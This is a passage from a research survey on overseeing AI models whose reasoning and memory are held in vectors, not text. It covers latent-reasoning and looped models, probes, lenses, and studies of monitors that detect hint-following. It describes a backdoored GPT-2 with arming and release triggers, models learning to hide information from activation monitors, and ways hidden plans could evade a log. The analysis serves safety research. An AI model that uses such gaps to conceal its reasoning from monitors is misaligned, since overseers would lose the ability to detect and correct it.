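| Transcript | 40 kilobytes | 40 megabytes |
| State of Mamba-2.8B | 10.5 megabytes | 10.5 gigabytes |
| Updated weights of a TTT-E2E model with 760 million parameters | 176 megabytes | 176 gigabytes |

(The TTT-E2E model updates 88 million of its parameters.)

Text takes little space to store, but replaying it takes a lot of compute. Reconstructing the state after 1,000 sessions means processing 10 million tokens. Saving a copy of the state every 100 sessions reduces this to at most 1 million tokens, and takes a hundredth of the storage needed to save a copy after every session. Rounding is also a bigger problem for test-time training than for Mamba, because the update rule in test-time training has no retention factor that shrinks old errors. Small differences between the replay and the original may therefore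 persist from one session to the next.

Keeping a complete log conflicts with privacy. If a user deletes a conversation, the operator can no longer replay it, but its effects remain in the saved vectors. To remove them, the operator could restore a copy of the vectors saved before the conversation and replay the later sessions, although the model's replies in those sessions may repeat what the user wanted to delete. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) lists verifying deletion as an unsolved problem even for agents in general, many of which store text.

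**Resetting the state.** A full reset after every session removes the problem, but also the benefits of memory. Letting memory expire less often preserves some of those benefits. If the operator resets the memory after every 10 runs, the longest chain is only 10 times as deep as a single run, and testers have to cover histories of only 10 sessions. Limiting the number of runs also makes the bound based on that number more informative; Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider it too high to be useful. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends expiry, separate memories for each user, review before anything enters long-term memory, and the ability to revoke it later. With separate memories, an auditor can replay one user's history without anyone else's transcripts.

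**Testing aged copies.** A saved state lets testers run the actual memory that a deployed model has built up. They could proceed as follows:

1. Make a separate copy of the aged model for each test prompt, so that no test affects the next one or the user's real memory. This matters especially for test-time training, because a long test would itself change the weights.
2. Give the same prompts to a fresh model and to one that has processed a harmless history of the same length. The latter shows whether the content of the memory matters or only its size.
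3. Repeat the test at several ages.
4. If only the aged copy fails, run the prompt on earlier saved versions to find the session after which the behaviour changed.

If the aged copy misbehaves on 1 per cent of the relevant prompts, 300 random prompts have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one failure. Testers can also run a few prompts on many users' states. Running 20 prompts on each of 10,000 users' states would take 200,000 short runs and cover histories that no tester would have thought to invent. But testers would detect a dangerous state only if one of the 20 prompts triggered the behaviour, so they would have to find the right prompt instead of the right history. The method also requires permission to experiment on users' memories.

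**Restricting memory to text.** Written notes let people read, search and delete individual memories, and they add no opaque depth. But they can't fully replace updated weights. TTT-E2E improved prediction while recalling almost no exact details, so part of what it learns from a text may be hard to write down in a note.

Readable notes that are harmless individually can also cause harm in combination. Al-Tawaha and colleagues describe an assistant that processed two emails promising severance pay, £15,000 to one employee and £25,000 to another. It summarised these amounts as a range for European staff, then told a third employee to expect £20,000. A reviewer would probably have approved both emails and perhaps the summary.

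For this reason, they built a monitor that examines each question together with the retrieved notes before the agent answers. It caught 97 and 98 per cent of the failures on the two artificial histories. Its combined scores for accuracy and coverage imply that only about half of its alarms on the medical history were correct, and about 40 per cent of those on the registrar's. An operator could respond to an alarm by removing the suspicious notes or having the agent answer without memory, but this would sometimes make a safe answer less useful. The monitor compares the names and facts in the question with those in the notes, so it can't be applied to a bank of vectors or a set of updated weights.

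## Reasoning in vectors compared with reasoning in text

Latent reasoning makes a model harder to audit within a single conversation, much as stored vectors make it harder to audit across conversations. Researchers can now partly measure how much harder monitoring becomes, because they have trained the same small model to reason in text and in vectors and tried to detect the same behaviour in both versions.

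### Feeding the last vector back

An ordinary language model turns the vector from its last layer into probabilities, samples a token, and looks up that token's embedding (its input vector) for the next step. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduces COCONUT (Chain of Continuous Thought), a method that skips the sampling and lookup during reasoning. A marker after the question switches the model into a latent mode, where the last layer's vector at one position becomes the input at the next. After a fixed number of vectors, another marker switches the model back to text to write the answer.

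A pretrained model has never received such inputs, so the training introduces them gradually:

1. The model learns to write out its full reasoning.
2. The trainers delete the first written step, put one or two vectors in its place, and train the model to predict the rest of the text.
3. They do the same with the next step, and continue until only vectors stand between the question and the answer.

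The loss is computed only on the remaining text, so training rewards a vector for helping to predict later steps and the answer, but doesn't require it to preserve the meaning of the sentence it replaced.

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, replaced the stages with a single round of training in which one model plays two roles. As the teacher, it learns to write the reasoning and the answer. As the student, it produces six vectors and then the answer. At the colon in "The answer is:", training pulls the student's activations towards the teacher's in all $M$ layers by reducing the average difference

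$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{l=1}^{M}\left|h^{\,l}_{\text{teacher}} - h^{\,l}_{\text{student}}\right|$$

This gives the student a target for its activations just before the answer, but still no target for any individual vector.

| Method, model and test | No reasoning | Vectors | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCONUT, GPT-2, GSM8K | 16.5% | 34.1% | 42.9% |
| COCONUT, GPT-2, ProsQA | 76.7% | 97.0% | 77.5% |
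| CODI, GPT-2, GSM8K | 19.1% | 43.7% | 44.1% |
| CODI, Llama 3.2 1B, GSM8K | 30.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |

ProsQA consists of puzzles about invented categories, such as whether Tom is a "lempus" or a "scrompus", given a list of rules like "Every terpus is a brimpus". COCONUT's large lead there is weak evidence that the vectors help, because the model still scored 95.5 per cent when Hao and colleagues used the same staged training but put nothing in place of the deleted steps. On GSM8K, the same control scored 21.6 per cent, so the vectors help with school mathematics.

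This control also limits Hao and colleagues' well-known interpretation of COCONUT's reasoning as a search that keeps several paths open at once. They made the model switch to text early and measured how likely it was to name each category next. In one puzzle, the most likely category after one vector had a probability of 0.33, and after two vectors the model gave 0.87 to a category on a different branch. The vectors may well hold several options, but a model without them solves the puzzles almost as often.

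COCONUT's benefit shrank in larger models. Compared with answering directly, it raised GSM8K scores from 26.0 to 31.7 per cent in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and from 42.2 to 43.6 per cent in one with 8 billion. Hao and colleagues suggest that long training on language makes it harder for a model to switch to reasoning in vectors. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) also applies the staged training to models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, but with fewer passes over the data, on the grounds that stronger models learn the format quickly.

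Latent mode involves no randomness, so anyone with the weights and the question can still replay these models' reasoning by recomputing every vector. But the auditor loses the readable steps and has to find another way to tell what the vectors contribute.

### A vector alongside ordinary text

A newer design keeps the written reasoning and adds a vector to it. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that a token carries little information. The model's vocabulary has 100,352 tokens, so each token carries at most 17 bits from the last layer back to the first. The last layer's vector has 1,536 numbers, or about 24,600 bits at 16 bits per number. The vector's nominal capacity is nearly 1,500 times that of a token, though a model can't use all of it reliably.

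The model samples a token as usual, then combines its embedding $e_t$ with the previous vector $h_{t-1}$:

$$\text{input}_t = W^H h_{t-1} \odot \sigma(W^G e_t)$$

$W^H$ and $W^G$ are learned matrices, $\sigma$ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors element by element. The token therefore controls how much of each part of the vector passes through.

Each input now depends on the result at the previous token, which would normally prevent the model from training on a whole text at once. Wang and colleagues avoid this by processing the text in the ordinary way, shifting the resulting vectors one position to the right, and processing the whole text again with these vectors mixed in. They do this only in the last quarter of training. Models trained with at most two such passes became unstable when the feedback continued for longer, but using three passes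 in 3 per cent of batches kept them stable.

The largest runs trained models with 1 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens. After instruction tuning, the best version scored 73.1 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 68.4 per cent for a standard transformer trained on the same number of tokens and 70.1 per cent for one trained on a trillion. On HumanEval, a programming test, it scored 48.8 per cent, compared with 44.9 and 50.0 per cent for the same two transformers. The extra passes meant that training took as much computation as an ordinary run on 600 billion tokens, so part of the gain over the 400-billion-token transformer comes from more computation. The trained model needs less than 1 per cent more computation per token than a standard transformer, which gives developers a commercial reason to adopt the design.

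A monitor can still read the text, but the hidden computation no longer has to pass through it, so opaque serial depth grows with every token. Before instruction tuning, the model often wrote shorter solutions with feedback than without it. This would be expected if the vector carried steps that the model would otherwise write down, although the experiment doesn't show which steps. The effect was weaker after instruction tuning, perhaps because the model had learned to imitate fully written solutions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their design makes the chain of thought harder to monitor, and suggest building probes that read the vectors.

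Such a probe could work from a saved transcript, but only if the replay includes the feedback. An ordinary pass over the text leaves it out and gives the wrong activations, while processing the text one token at a time recovers the correct ones. On four solutions averaging 420 tokens, three parallel passes came close, with errors of about 1.2 per cent in the cached keys and values, compared with about 1 per cent from rounding differences alone.

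*Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) lets each layer read the previous token's outputs from the same layer and every layer above it, so a monitor for that design would have more than one vector per token to examine.

### A controlled comparison

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) tests whether latent reasoning makes a specific behaviour harder to detect. It compares four versions of Llama 3.2 1B: one that answers directly, one that writes its reasoning, one that uses CODI, and one that uses SIM-CoT. SIM-CoT adds to CODI a decoder trained to reconstruct each written step from the corresponding vector.

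The monitor has to detect whether the model relied on a hint. The researchers ask each question twice, once unchanged and once with a hint such as "I think the answer is 1020 but I'm curious to hear what you think". The model relied on the hint if it gives the hinted answer only when the hint is present. The monitor sees only the hinted run, so it has to infer whether the model would have answered differently without the hint.

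The test uses only correct hints, so an answer that matches the hint may come from the hint or from the model's own work. If a hint were wrong, the model would rarely reach the same answer on its own, so a monitor could detect reliance on the hint just by checking whether the answer matches it.

On GSM8K, the hint raised the original direct-answer model's accuracy from 25.5 to 47.5 per cent but lowered the original CODI model's from 55.5 to 30.7 per cent. Ferreira and colleagues therefore fine-tuned every model on a mixture of questions with and without hints. They tracked the total effect, which is the rate of hinted answers with the hint minus the rate without it, and saved a copy of the model whenever this effect had grown by more than 3 percentage points. The final CODI models gave the correct answer 94.5 per cent of the time with the hint and 54.4 per cent without it, a total effect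 of about 40 points. The researchers did three training runs for each type of model and saved six to ten copies per run, so they could compare monitors at many levels of hint use.

The monitors had different access:

- A simple rule raised an alarm whenever the answer matched the hint.
- Qwen3-14B, a larger language model, read the written reasoning and judged whether the hint had steered the answer.
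- A fine-tuned language model read the hinted question and the visible output, which includes reasoning only for the model that writes it.
- For the latent models, a fine-tuned monitor also read words recovered from the vectors, either the ten most likely words for each vector under the logit lens or the text from SIM-CoT's decoder.
- A probe read the model's activations at the answer.

The table gives the average AUROC of the fine-tuned monitors and the probe on the kind of question they were trained on. The general-knowledge questions come from ECQA, a multiple-choice test of common sense.

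| Task and what the monitor reads | Direct answer | Written reasoning | CODI | SIM-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, visible text | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Mathematics, logit lens words | – | – | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Mathematics, decoder text | – | – | – | 0.83 |
| Mathematics, activations | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Common sense, visible text | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Common sense, logit lens words | – | – | 0.77 | 0.77 |
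| Common sense, decoder text | – | – | – | 0.80 |
| Common sense, activations | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

(These values follow from the scores on new data and the average changes that Ferreira and colleagues report, so the last digit may be off by one.)

In mathematics, written reasoning clearly helps a monitor that sees only text. When the monitor has access to the activations, the difference between written and latent reasoning almost disappears. On common-sense questions, written reasoning doesn't help, and the monitor does worse on the model that writes out its reasoning than on the three that show only an answer.

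The reason seems to be how easily the model can write reasoning that fits the hinted answer. In one mathematics example, the model calculates 80 and then answers 60. On mathematics questions, the answer contradicted the last calculation 79 per cent of the time when the model had relied on the hint, but only 4 per cent of the time when it had not. On common-sense questions, the reasoning failed to mention the chosen option 26 per cent of the time when the model had relied on the hint and 7 per cent when it had not. To test this explanation, Ferreira and colleagues took the common-sense cases where the model had relied on the hint and replaced its reasoning with reasoning from another randomly chosen question. This created a mismatch between the reasoning and the answer, and the monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

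SIM-CoT's training ties each vector to a written step, but its decoder gave disappointing results. On common-sense questions, its output became variations on "People ...". The logit lens output was no more readable on those questions, but in mathematics it often included numbers from the calculation.

### How much the hints can tell

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitorability depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the model reasoned in text, but their results on new data qualify this. When they applied the mathematics monitors to another set of arithmetic problems, the probe scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on all four models. On questions about social situations, its score fell to 0.74 for CODI (a drop of 0.17) and to 0.53 for SIM-CoT (a drop of 0.25), which is barely better than guessing. For the model that writes its reasoning, it fell only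 0.05, to 0.76. A probe on vectors may therefore need more retraining when the subject changes, although the score for CODI was still close to the score for the model that writes its reasoning.

A monitor could also score well in this design without learning anything about the reasoning. A correct hint can change the answer only if the model would otherwise have got the question wrong, so a monitor can estimate how hard each question is for the model and predict reliance on the hint for the hard ones. The direct-answer model has no intermediate reasoning, yet a monitor given only its question and answer scored 0.87 in mathematics. Training a monitor on the questions alone would show how much of each score comes from difficulty.

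The tasks are also short, with the mathematics problems taking about three written steps on average and the common-sense questions about two. Following a hint takes no reasoning, so the model can do what the monitor is looking for without using its chain of thought. The experiment supports only the conclusion that, in models with 1 billion parameters, an overseer with access to the activations and labelled examples can detect hint-following about as well in latent reasoning as in written reasoning. It doesn't test whether an overseer could follow a long plan carried out in vectors. The fine-tuning also taught the models to use hints, and a habit that emerges during ordinary training might leave different traces.

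### Probing for a planted flaw

Hint use shows up in the answer, but a more worrying model would reason towards harm and still give a harmless answer. In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) imitated such a model by training GPT-2 (124 million parameters) in the style of COCONUT on 10,000 social situations, each with a moral and an immoral line of reasoning. The test set had another 1,000 situations. Two artificial trigger tokens controlled which line of reasoning the model learned to follow and what it learned to output.

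| Triggers in the prompt | Reasoning in training | Output in training | Moral outputs in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Moral | Moral | 94.2% |
| Arming trigger | Immoral | Moral | 91.7% |
| Release trigger | Moral | Moral | 93.8% |
| Both | Immoral | Immoral | 12.4% |

With only the arming trigger, the model behaves almost normally, but adding the release trigger makes it give harmful answers. Ramjee therefore counts the model as armed if the release trigger would have this effect. This labels the hidden condition without requiring anyone to interpret the vectors.

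Ramjee trained linear probes to distinguish prompts with both triggers from prompts with only the release trigger. An auditor could label these prompts from behaviour because the outputs differ. Ramjee then tested the probes on prompts with only the arming trigger and prompts with neither, where the outputs look alike. Accuracy fell at every step, from 89.4 per cent on the first of six vectors to 58.3 per cent on the sixth, where chance is 50. Ramjee suggests that the model plans a harmful answer early and then suppresses it, and concludes that monitors should concentrate on the early vectors.

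The probe may only be detecting a trace of the arming trigger. Keeping the release trigger constant in the training comparison prevents the probe from relying on that trigger, but the arming trigger is present in one group and absent from the other in both training and testing. A probe that detected only its trace would pass the test, and its accuracy would fall as the trace faded. The best result also comes from the first vector, which the model produces in an ordinary pass over the prompt before any vector is fed back, when latent reasoning has barely begun. A better control would use an equally distinctive trigger that training has linked to moral reasoning. If the probe flagged that trigger too, it would be detecting triggers in general.

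### Recovering the steps of a calculation

Researchers use a probe to answer one question they chose in advance, whereas decoding is an attempt to recover the reasoning itself. So far, decoding works best on arithmetic. Ferreira and colleagues describe a method by Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), who apply the logit lens to the vectors of COCONUT and CODI and use rules specific to mathematics to partially reconstruct the intermediate calculations.

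One GSM8K problem shows why arithmetic reasoning is easier to recover from vectors. A company has 600 employees, of whom 30 per cent got a promotion and 10 per cent a bonus, and the question is how many got neither. The expected steps give 180, 60, 240 and 360. If the logit lens shows "180" and "60" in the vectors, an investigator can infer the missing operations, because few combinations of the numbers in the question produce those values, and can then check the result against the known solution. An argument about someone's motives has no list of expected values to check against, and a few words read from the vectors could fit many different arguments.

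Even in arithmetic, decoding a number from a vector doesn't prove that the model used it, as the earlier experiments on decoding and causation showed. Activation patching provides better evidence. According to Ferreira and colleagues, Cywiński and colleagues (2025) used it to show that CODI's vectors can store intermediate results. But Dilgren and Wiegreffe and one other study found that removing the vectors altogether doesn't lower accuracy on common-sense questions. Failure to decode the vectors on those questions may therefore mean that they contain little reasoning.

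### DiffusionGemma between its drafts

The largest test of reading vectors as words was done on DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model that Google DeepMind adapted from a Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters. It starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises all of them together, usually in 12 to 16 steps and at most 48. It writes longer texts one block at a time. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) examines what the model passes from one draft to the next.

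Each draft hands on its tokens and a vector for every position. To compute the vectors $S$, the model turns its scores $\hat{\ell}$ for all the words into probabilities and averages the word embeddings $W_E$ accordingly:

$$S = \text{softmax}(\hat{\ell})\,W_E$$

If the model gives "8" a probability of 0.6 and "9" a probability of 0.4, the vector is 0.6 times the embedding of "8" plus 0.4 times that of "9". This is called a token superposition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count it as readable, but Sheffield and colleagues do not. The bound on opaque serial depth is 1.1 times that of the corresponding Gemma model if the drafts count as readable and 28.6 times if they don't.

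Engels and colleagues tested whether the vectors carry anything besides a few likely words. At each position, they kept the probabilities of the top candidates and spread the remaining probability evenly over all other words, which removes any information encoded in the small probabilities. Performance on programming, mathematics and science tests did not change when they kept eight words per position, or only words with a probability above 3 per cent.

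Engels and colleagues then classified the surviving words, using 800 prompts from real users. With the 3 per cent threshold, more than 85 per cent were guesses at the final text even in the earliest drafts. But they defined a guess broadly, as any word that ends up within ten positions or any of the 50 words closest in meaning to one of those, so up to about a thousand different words can qualify at each position. With the eight-word rule, many words in later drafts fitted none of the categories. These are probably noise, because the model's top choice has nearly all the probability by then, but the researchers can't rule out that they carry hidden reasoning.

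DiffusionGemma and its Gemma counterpart scored about the same on the monitorability tests by Guan and colleagues, even though DiffusionGemma had shorter chains of thought, which usually make monitoring harder. But its answers spanned many blocks, which the model writes in order like any other language model, so the tests provide little evidence about reasoning within a single block. Engels and colleagues also left out five tests because at least one model hardly reacted to the altered prompt, and a sixth because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved.

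A reader of the finished text can miss steps in the model's reasoning, as two examples show. In one, the model was told to say how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 before explaining its answer. It first wrote 9, filled in the explanation, and then corrected the answer to 8, but the finished text looks as if the answer came first. In the other, the model had to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, while replacing the final digit 3 with the word "Gold". In some runs, it wrote the 3, used it to calculate later terms, and only then replaced it, so the 3 does not appear in the output.

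A monitor could catch both cases by reading the intermediate drafts. This would require extracting the probabilities at every step and giving the monitor much more text to read, which would cost more. Brown-Cohen and colleagues pointed out that even readable drafts may not show why an answer changed.

### Can decoding replace written reasoning?

Engels and colleagues warn that their reassuring results may not hold for future models. DiffusionGemma's vectors are mixtures of word embeddings by construction, which makes them unusually easy to translate into words. A design that doesn't build vectors this way, or extensive reinforcement learning that rewards only the final result, could make the vectors much harder to interpret. Larger blocks would also let a model do complex reasoning before it commits to any text.

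The small latent models COCONUT and CODI have a similar advantage because they learned from written solutions, and the numbers that investigators find in their vectors are numbers from those solutions. When Hao and colleagues trained COCONUT without the written steps, it scored 14.4 per cent on GSM8K, slightly worse than a model with no reasoning. If developers learn to train latent reasoning without written solutions, the model may develop intermediate steps that appear in no human solution, and a decoder would have no correct translation to learn from.

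Probes don't need vectors to be translated into text, but somebody has to decide which behaviour to look for. A person reading a chain of thought can notice something nobody was looking for, such as a flaw in the test itself. Probes may also fail if training pushes a model to evade them. Ferreira and colleagues point to studies in which models learned to hide information from monitors that read their activations.

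Defenders of latent reasoning can reply that written reasoning can also be inaccurate. Models often follow a cue in the prompt without mentioning it, or write a justification after settling on an answer. On the common-sense questions, for example, the written reasoning still mentioned the chosen option in about three-quarters of the cases where the model had relied on the hint. Training against a monitor can also teach a model to disguise its written reasoning. A fair comparison therefore has to account for errors in both decoding and written reasoning. In the hint experiments, a probe on CODI's activations did better than a monitor reading written reasoning about common-sense questions.

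This reply is weaker for long tasks, where an ordinary transformer has to put some of its intermediate results into text, even if what it writes about its motives is misleading. None of these experiments measures how well a probe or decoder makes up for the loss of that text. A direct test would train the same model to solve long problems both in text and in vectors, hide a harmful subgoal in the middle of some solutions, and test whether monitors can find it. Current latent models are too weak for this, since CODI trails written reasoning by six percentage points on school mathematics at 1 billion parameters. The full-bandwidth transformer is a more practical candidate, because it can run with its feedback on or off using the same weights.

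## Looped transformers read between passes

A looped transformer runs the same layers on a token repeatedly, and each pass produces new activations. The model's own output layers can often turn these into a prediction of the next word, so a monitor could record what the model would have written if it had stopped after each pass. Researchers have tested how much of the hidden reasoning this record reveals.

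### How Huginn loops

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, introduced the best-studied example, Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters and eight layers in three parts:

- The prelude $P$ (two layers) turns the tokens $x$ into vectors $e$.
- The recurrent block $R$ (four layers) updates a state $s$ and runs $r$ times.
- The coda $C$ (two layers and the output step) turns the last state into probabilities $p$ for the next token.

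$$e = P(x), \qquad s_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}), \qquad p = C(s_r)$$

The starting state $s_0$ consists of random numbers, and the block receives $e$ again on every loop. Because the starting state contains no information, the model has to learn a procedure that reaches much the same result from any starting state. When Geiping and colleagues restarted the loop from different random states, the model followed similar paths. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) compares designs of matched size and finds no consistent advantage in a random start, so later models may not need one. An auditor could then replay a session without knowing the random numbers.

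During training, the number of loops varied at random from one sequence to the next, which lets the user choose the number later. The average was 32, but most values were smaller and a few were much larger. At 32 loops, each token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. When the model could also write out its reasoning, it solved none of the GSM8K mathematics problems with one loop and 34.8 per cent with 32. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, its score rose from 34.9 to 69.9 per cent.

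The model rarely ran only one loop during training, so these comparisons exaggerate the benefit of looping. Geiping and colleagues also trained a version that never loops. After 180 billion tokens of training, it scored 1.8 per cent on GSM8K, while the looped model scored 9.0 per cent. But the looped model did far more computation per token.

A model built with loops may not use them. In one failed training run, the model predicted equally well with 1 loop and with 32 because it had learned to ignore the state from the previous loop.

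### What passes from one token to the next

In the standard version, the loop restarts at every token. Loop 5 at the current token reads the keys and values that loop 5 stored for earlier tokens, never those of a later loop. Huginn therefore carries forward a key-value cache, as any transformer does, but with more entries per token. It has no additional state like Mamba's. Arike (2025) concludes in *On Recent Results in LLM Latent Reasoning*, a review on LessWrong, that this version can't build hidden chains of reasoning of unlimited length.

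Huginn also has an optional mode in which each token's loop starts from the final state of the previous token. The model wasn't trained for this mode, but its predictions still settled one or two loops sooner with it. Arike considers this the most concerning part of the work because it would let a hidden chain continue from token to token. Huginn itself is less concerning because of two limits, though a developer could remove both. The benchmark results apparently don't use the mode, and training sent gradients through only the last eight loops, which did little to encourage long hidden plans.

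### Decoding Huginn's passes

In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for hidden reasoning steps in simple arithmetic. They told Huginn to answer immediately and ran it with 16 loops. They decoded its activations with the logit lens, which applies only the final output step, and with what they call the coda lens, which runs the two coda layers before that step.

The readings depended on both the layer and the lens. After the fourth layer of the recurrent block, the logit lens gave words such as "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens gave digits from the same activations. After the first layer, the logit lens gave mostly digits and the coda lens gave words such as "answer" and "clarification". An auditor who used one lens throughout would see meaningful content seem to appear and disappear on every loop, only because the lens failed to read it at some layers.

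Lu and colleagues then used the better lens for each layer to look for intermediate results. If Huginn calculates 2 × 3 + 1 by first getting 6 and then 7, "6" should rise in the ranking of likely words before "7" does. They checked this on 67 problems that Huginn had answered correctly and in which both results were single digits. Both numbers rose quickly in the first few loops, with the final answer ahead of the intermediate result. In most examples, the intermediate result briefly ranked higher at around the sixth loop, which Lu and colleagues could not explain. They found little evidence of a step-by-step calculation, but they don't rule out one that these lenses can't detect.

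Huginn also did poorly on this kind of task, answering only 19 per cent of the full set of arithmetic questions correctly. On GSM8K without written reasoning, it scored 3.1 per cent with 4 loops, 4.9 per cent with 32 and 4.6 per cent with 256. With written reasoning, it scored at least 24.9 per cent. The extra loops thus helped much more when the model could also write its steps down. In a comment on Arike's review, the writer nostalgebraist had asked whether latent and written reasoning would replace or reinforce each other. These scores suggest that they reinforce each other in Huginn.

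### A more optimistic reading

Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, reached a much more favourable conclusion about the same model. They gave Huginn 260 four-option multiple-choice questions, ran 30 loops, and passed the state after each loop through the coda to track the probability of each option. They repeated each question with the options in 25 different orders.

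In one example, the model had to classify starfish. It first spread its probability across the options, then favoured "fish", and finally switched to "echinoderm", the correct answer. Cui and Ye counted a case as backtracking if one option led for at least three loops in a row and a different option later led for at least three and was the final answer. This happened in 32 per cent of cases, and the final answer was correct in 52 per cent of those. Accuracy was 34 per cent higher with backtracking than without it.

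The model also took longer to settle when the wrong options were plausible. It needed 54 per cent more loops than when they were obviously unrelated to the question. (The abstract describes this as a 54 per cent reduction for the easier version, but it comes to about 35 per cent.)

In 72 per cent of the switches, the model abandoned the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question. Cui and Ye compare this with a chance level of 25 per cent, but their figures for the three wrong options add up to 100 per cent. With only three possible options, chance would be 33 per cent, which is still well below 72. The figures include no switches away from the correct answer, either because there were none or because Cui and Ye didn't count them. Which of these is true matters for the claim that backtracking corrects errors, because a model that changes its mind could also abandon a correct answer.

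The two studies' results are compatible. Cui and Ye read the output of the fourth recurrent layer through the coda, the combination that Lu and colleagues also found readable. This gives exactly the probabilities the model would output if it stopped after that loop. But those probabilities show which answer the model currently favours, while Lu and colleagues were looking for the steps that lead to an answer. The coda predicts the next word, so if Huginn has computed that 2 × 3 is 6 and stops there, its best prediction may still be a guess at the final answer, and the 6 need not appear. Cui and Ye's data therefore do not establish their conclusion that the reasoning itself is readable.

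### Concepts that the answer doesn't contain

In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) studied the looped transformer Huginn with the Jacobian lens, which can show concepts that a model isn't about to write. They had also applied this lens to Mamba-2's state. They fitted separate lenses for different loops of Huginn, because each lens worked only over the one or two loops before its target. For the prompt "The capital city of the country famous for sushi is", "Tokyo" was readable by the second or third loop and at every later stage.

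Two interventions suggest that Huginn keeps recomputing this content rather than holding it in memory for 16 loops. When Wang and Reid stopped supplying the prompt from the eighth loop on, the correct answer's median rank fell from 11 to 2,749 within one loop, and it soon reached chance level. When they switched to a slightly different prompt partway through, the model gave the new prompt's answer in all 30 trials, even when the switch came at loop 12 of 16. The state on its own held information for only about two loops. This also suggests that in Huginn's optional mode, most of the information in the previous token's state would fade quickly.

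The lens can only find concepts that the model has represented. On a riddle about the former currency of a "boot-shaped country", Huginn wrongly answered the euro, and "Italy" hardly appeared in the lens's output at any depth. A monitor could see from this that the model had skipped the intermediate step. But when the model answers correctly, a missing concept is weak evidence that it skipped a step, since the earlier tests on Mamba-2 showed that the lens can miss a concept the model used.

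### Ouro's readable loops

Ouro, a family of looped models from ByteDance and several universities, uses a different training method that makes every loop's output easier to read. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained two sizes, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, on 7.7 trillion tokens. The model runs its entire stack of layers four times, and after each loop $t$ it predicts the next token. A small component called the exit gate assigns a probability $p_t$ to stopping there. If $\ell_t$ is the loss of the prediction after loop $t$, training minimises

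$$\sum_{t=1}^{4} p_t\,\ell_t - \beta H(p)$$

where $H(p)$ is larger when the gate spreads its probability over several loops, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this term. Without it, the gate would tend to put all its probability on the last loop, and the earlier loops would get little training.

The gate can also save computation by stopping the model early. In Wang and Reid's measurements of the larger model, the gate's average probabilities for the four loops were 0.03, 0.14, 0.34 and 0.49. These add up to 0.17 after two loops and 0.51 after three, so with a threshold of 0.5, the model would stop after the third.

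| | Huginn | Ouro-2.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the loop | 4 of 8 | All 48 |
| Loops in training | Random, 32 on average | 4 |
| Layers run per token | 132 at 32 loops | 192 |
| Prompt enters | On every loop | Once |
| Predictions that training scores | After the last loop | After every loop |
| State read directly gives the next token | 15–25% of the time | 64–71% at the ends of loops |

(The last row gives Wang and Reid's logit-lens results, which don't use Huginn's coda.)

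Partway through a loop, Ouro was no easier to read than an ordinary transformer, with a match of only 1 to 7 per cent. In a riddle about the boot-shaped country's currency, the Jacobian lens found only words such as "boots" and "footwear" in the first loop, then "Italy" in the second. For 47 + 38, the second loop's output already showed "eighty", although the full answer settled only in the fourth. Lu and colleagues had hoped to find intermediate steps like these in Huginn, but the Ouro examples come from a few selected prompts.

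Zhu and colleagues claim that the outputs of Ouro's successive loops agree with its final output more closely than written reasoning does, and interpret this as greater faithfulness. However, training gives all four loops the same target, so their outputs would tend to agree even if the early ones revealed nothing about why the model chose its answer.

### What a log of the loops adds

*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) recorded every loop of eight models. In Parcae, Rec-OLMo and the four Ouro models, the first loop already gave the final choice for 76 to 89 per cent of the tokens in an answer. In Huginn, it did so for 33 per cent, and it took 8 to 11 loops to reach 90 per cent.

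In a 1,000-token answer, Ouro's choice of token would therefore change after the first loop for roughly 110 to 240 tokens. A monitor could look for important changes among these, such as a switch from refusing a request to complying with it, and examine those tokens with probes or patching. It could also record the model's confidence at each loop, which the finished text doesn't show.

Interpretability work on one loop partly carries over to others. Olszowiec and colleagues found that attention heads mostly keep the same role across loops. Wang and Reid found that lenses fitted at different depths of Huginn were almost identical if they covered the same distance, so an auditor need not study every loop from scratch. Interventions are less convenient. In Ouro, an edit must be repeated in every remaining loop because the model tends to restore the original content. In Huginn, an edit has an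 effect only near the end of the process.

The number of changes is an unreliable measure of how hard the model is thinking. In tests by Olszowiec and colleagues, it differed by less than 0.08 per token between the easiest and hardest levels of a set of mathematics problems. This may be because most tokens in a written solution are routine words even when the problem is hard. Cui and Ye looked only at the token that gives the answer and found that difficulty did affect the number of changes there.

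The greater weakness of a log is that later loops don't use the words in it. In a written chain of thought, later steps have to build on the chosen tokens, but a looped model passes the whole vector from one loop to the next. In Huginn, this vector has a nominal capacity about 5,000 times that of a token. A plan could in principle occupy parts of the vector that hardly affect the next word, and the log would look normal.

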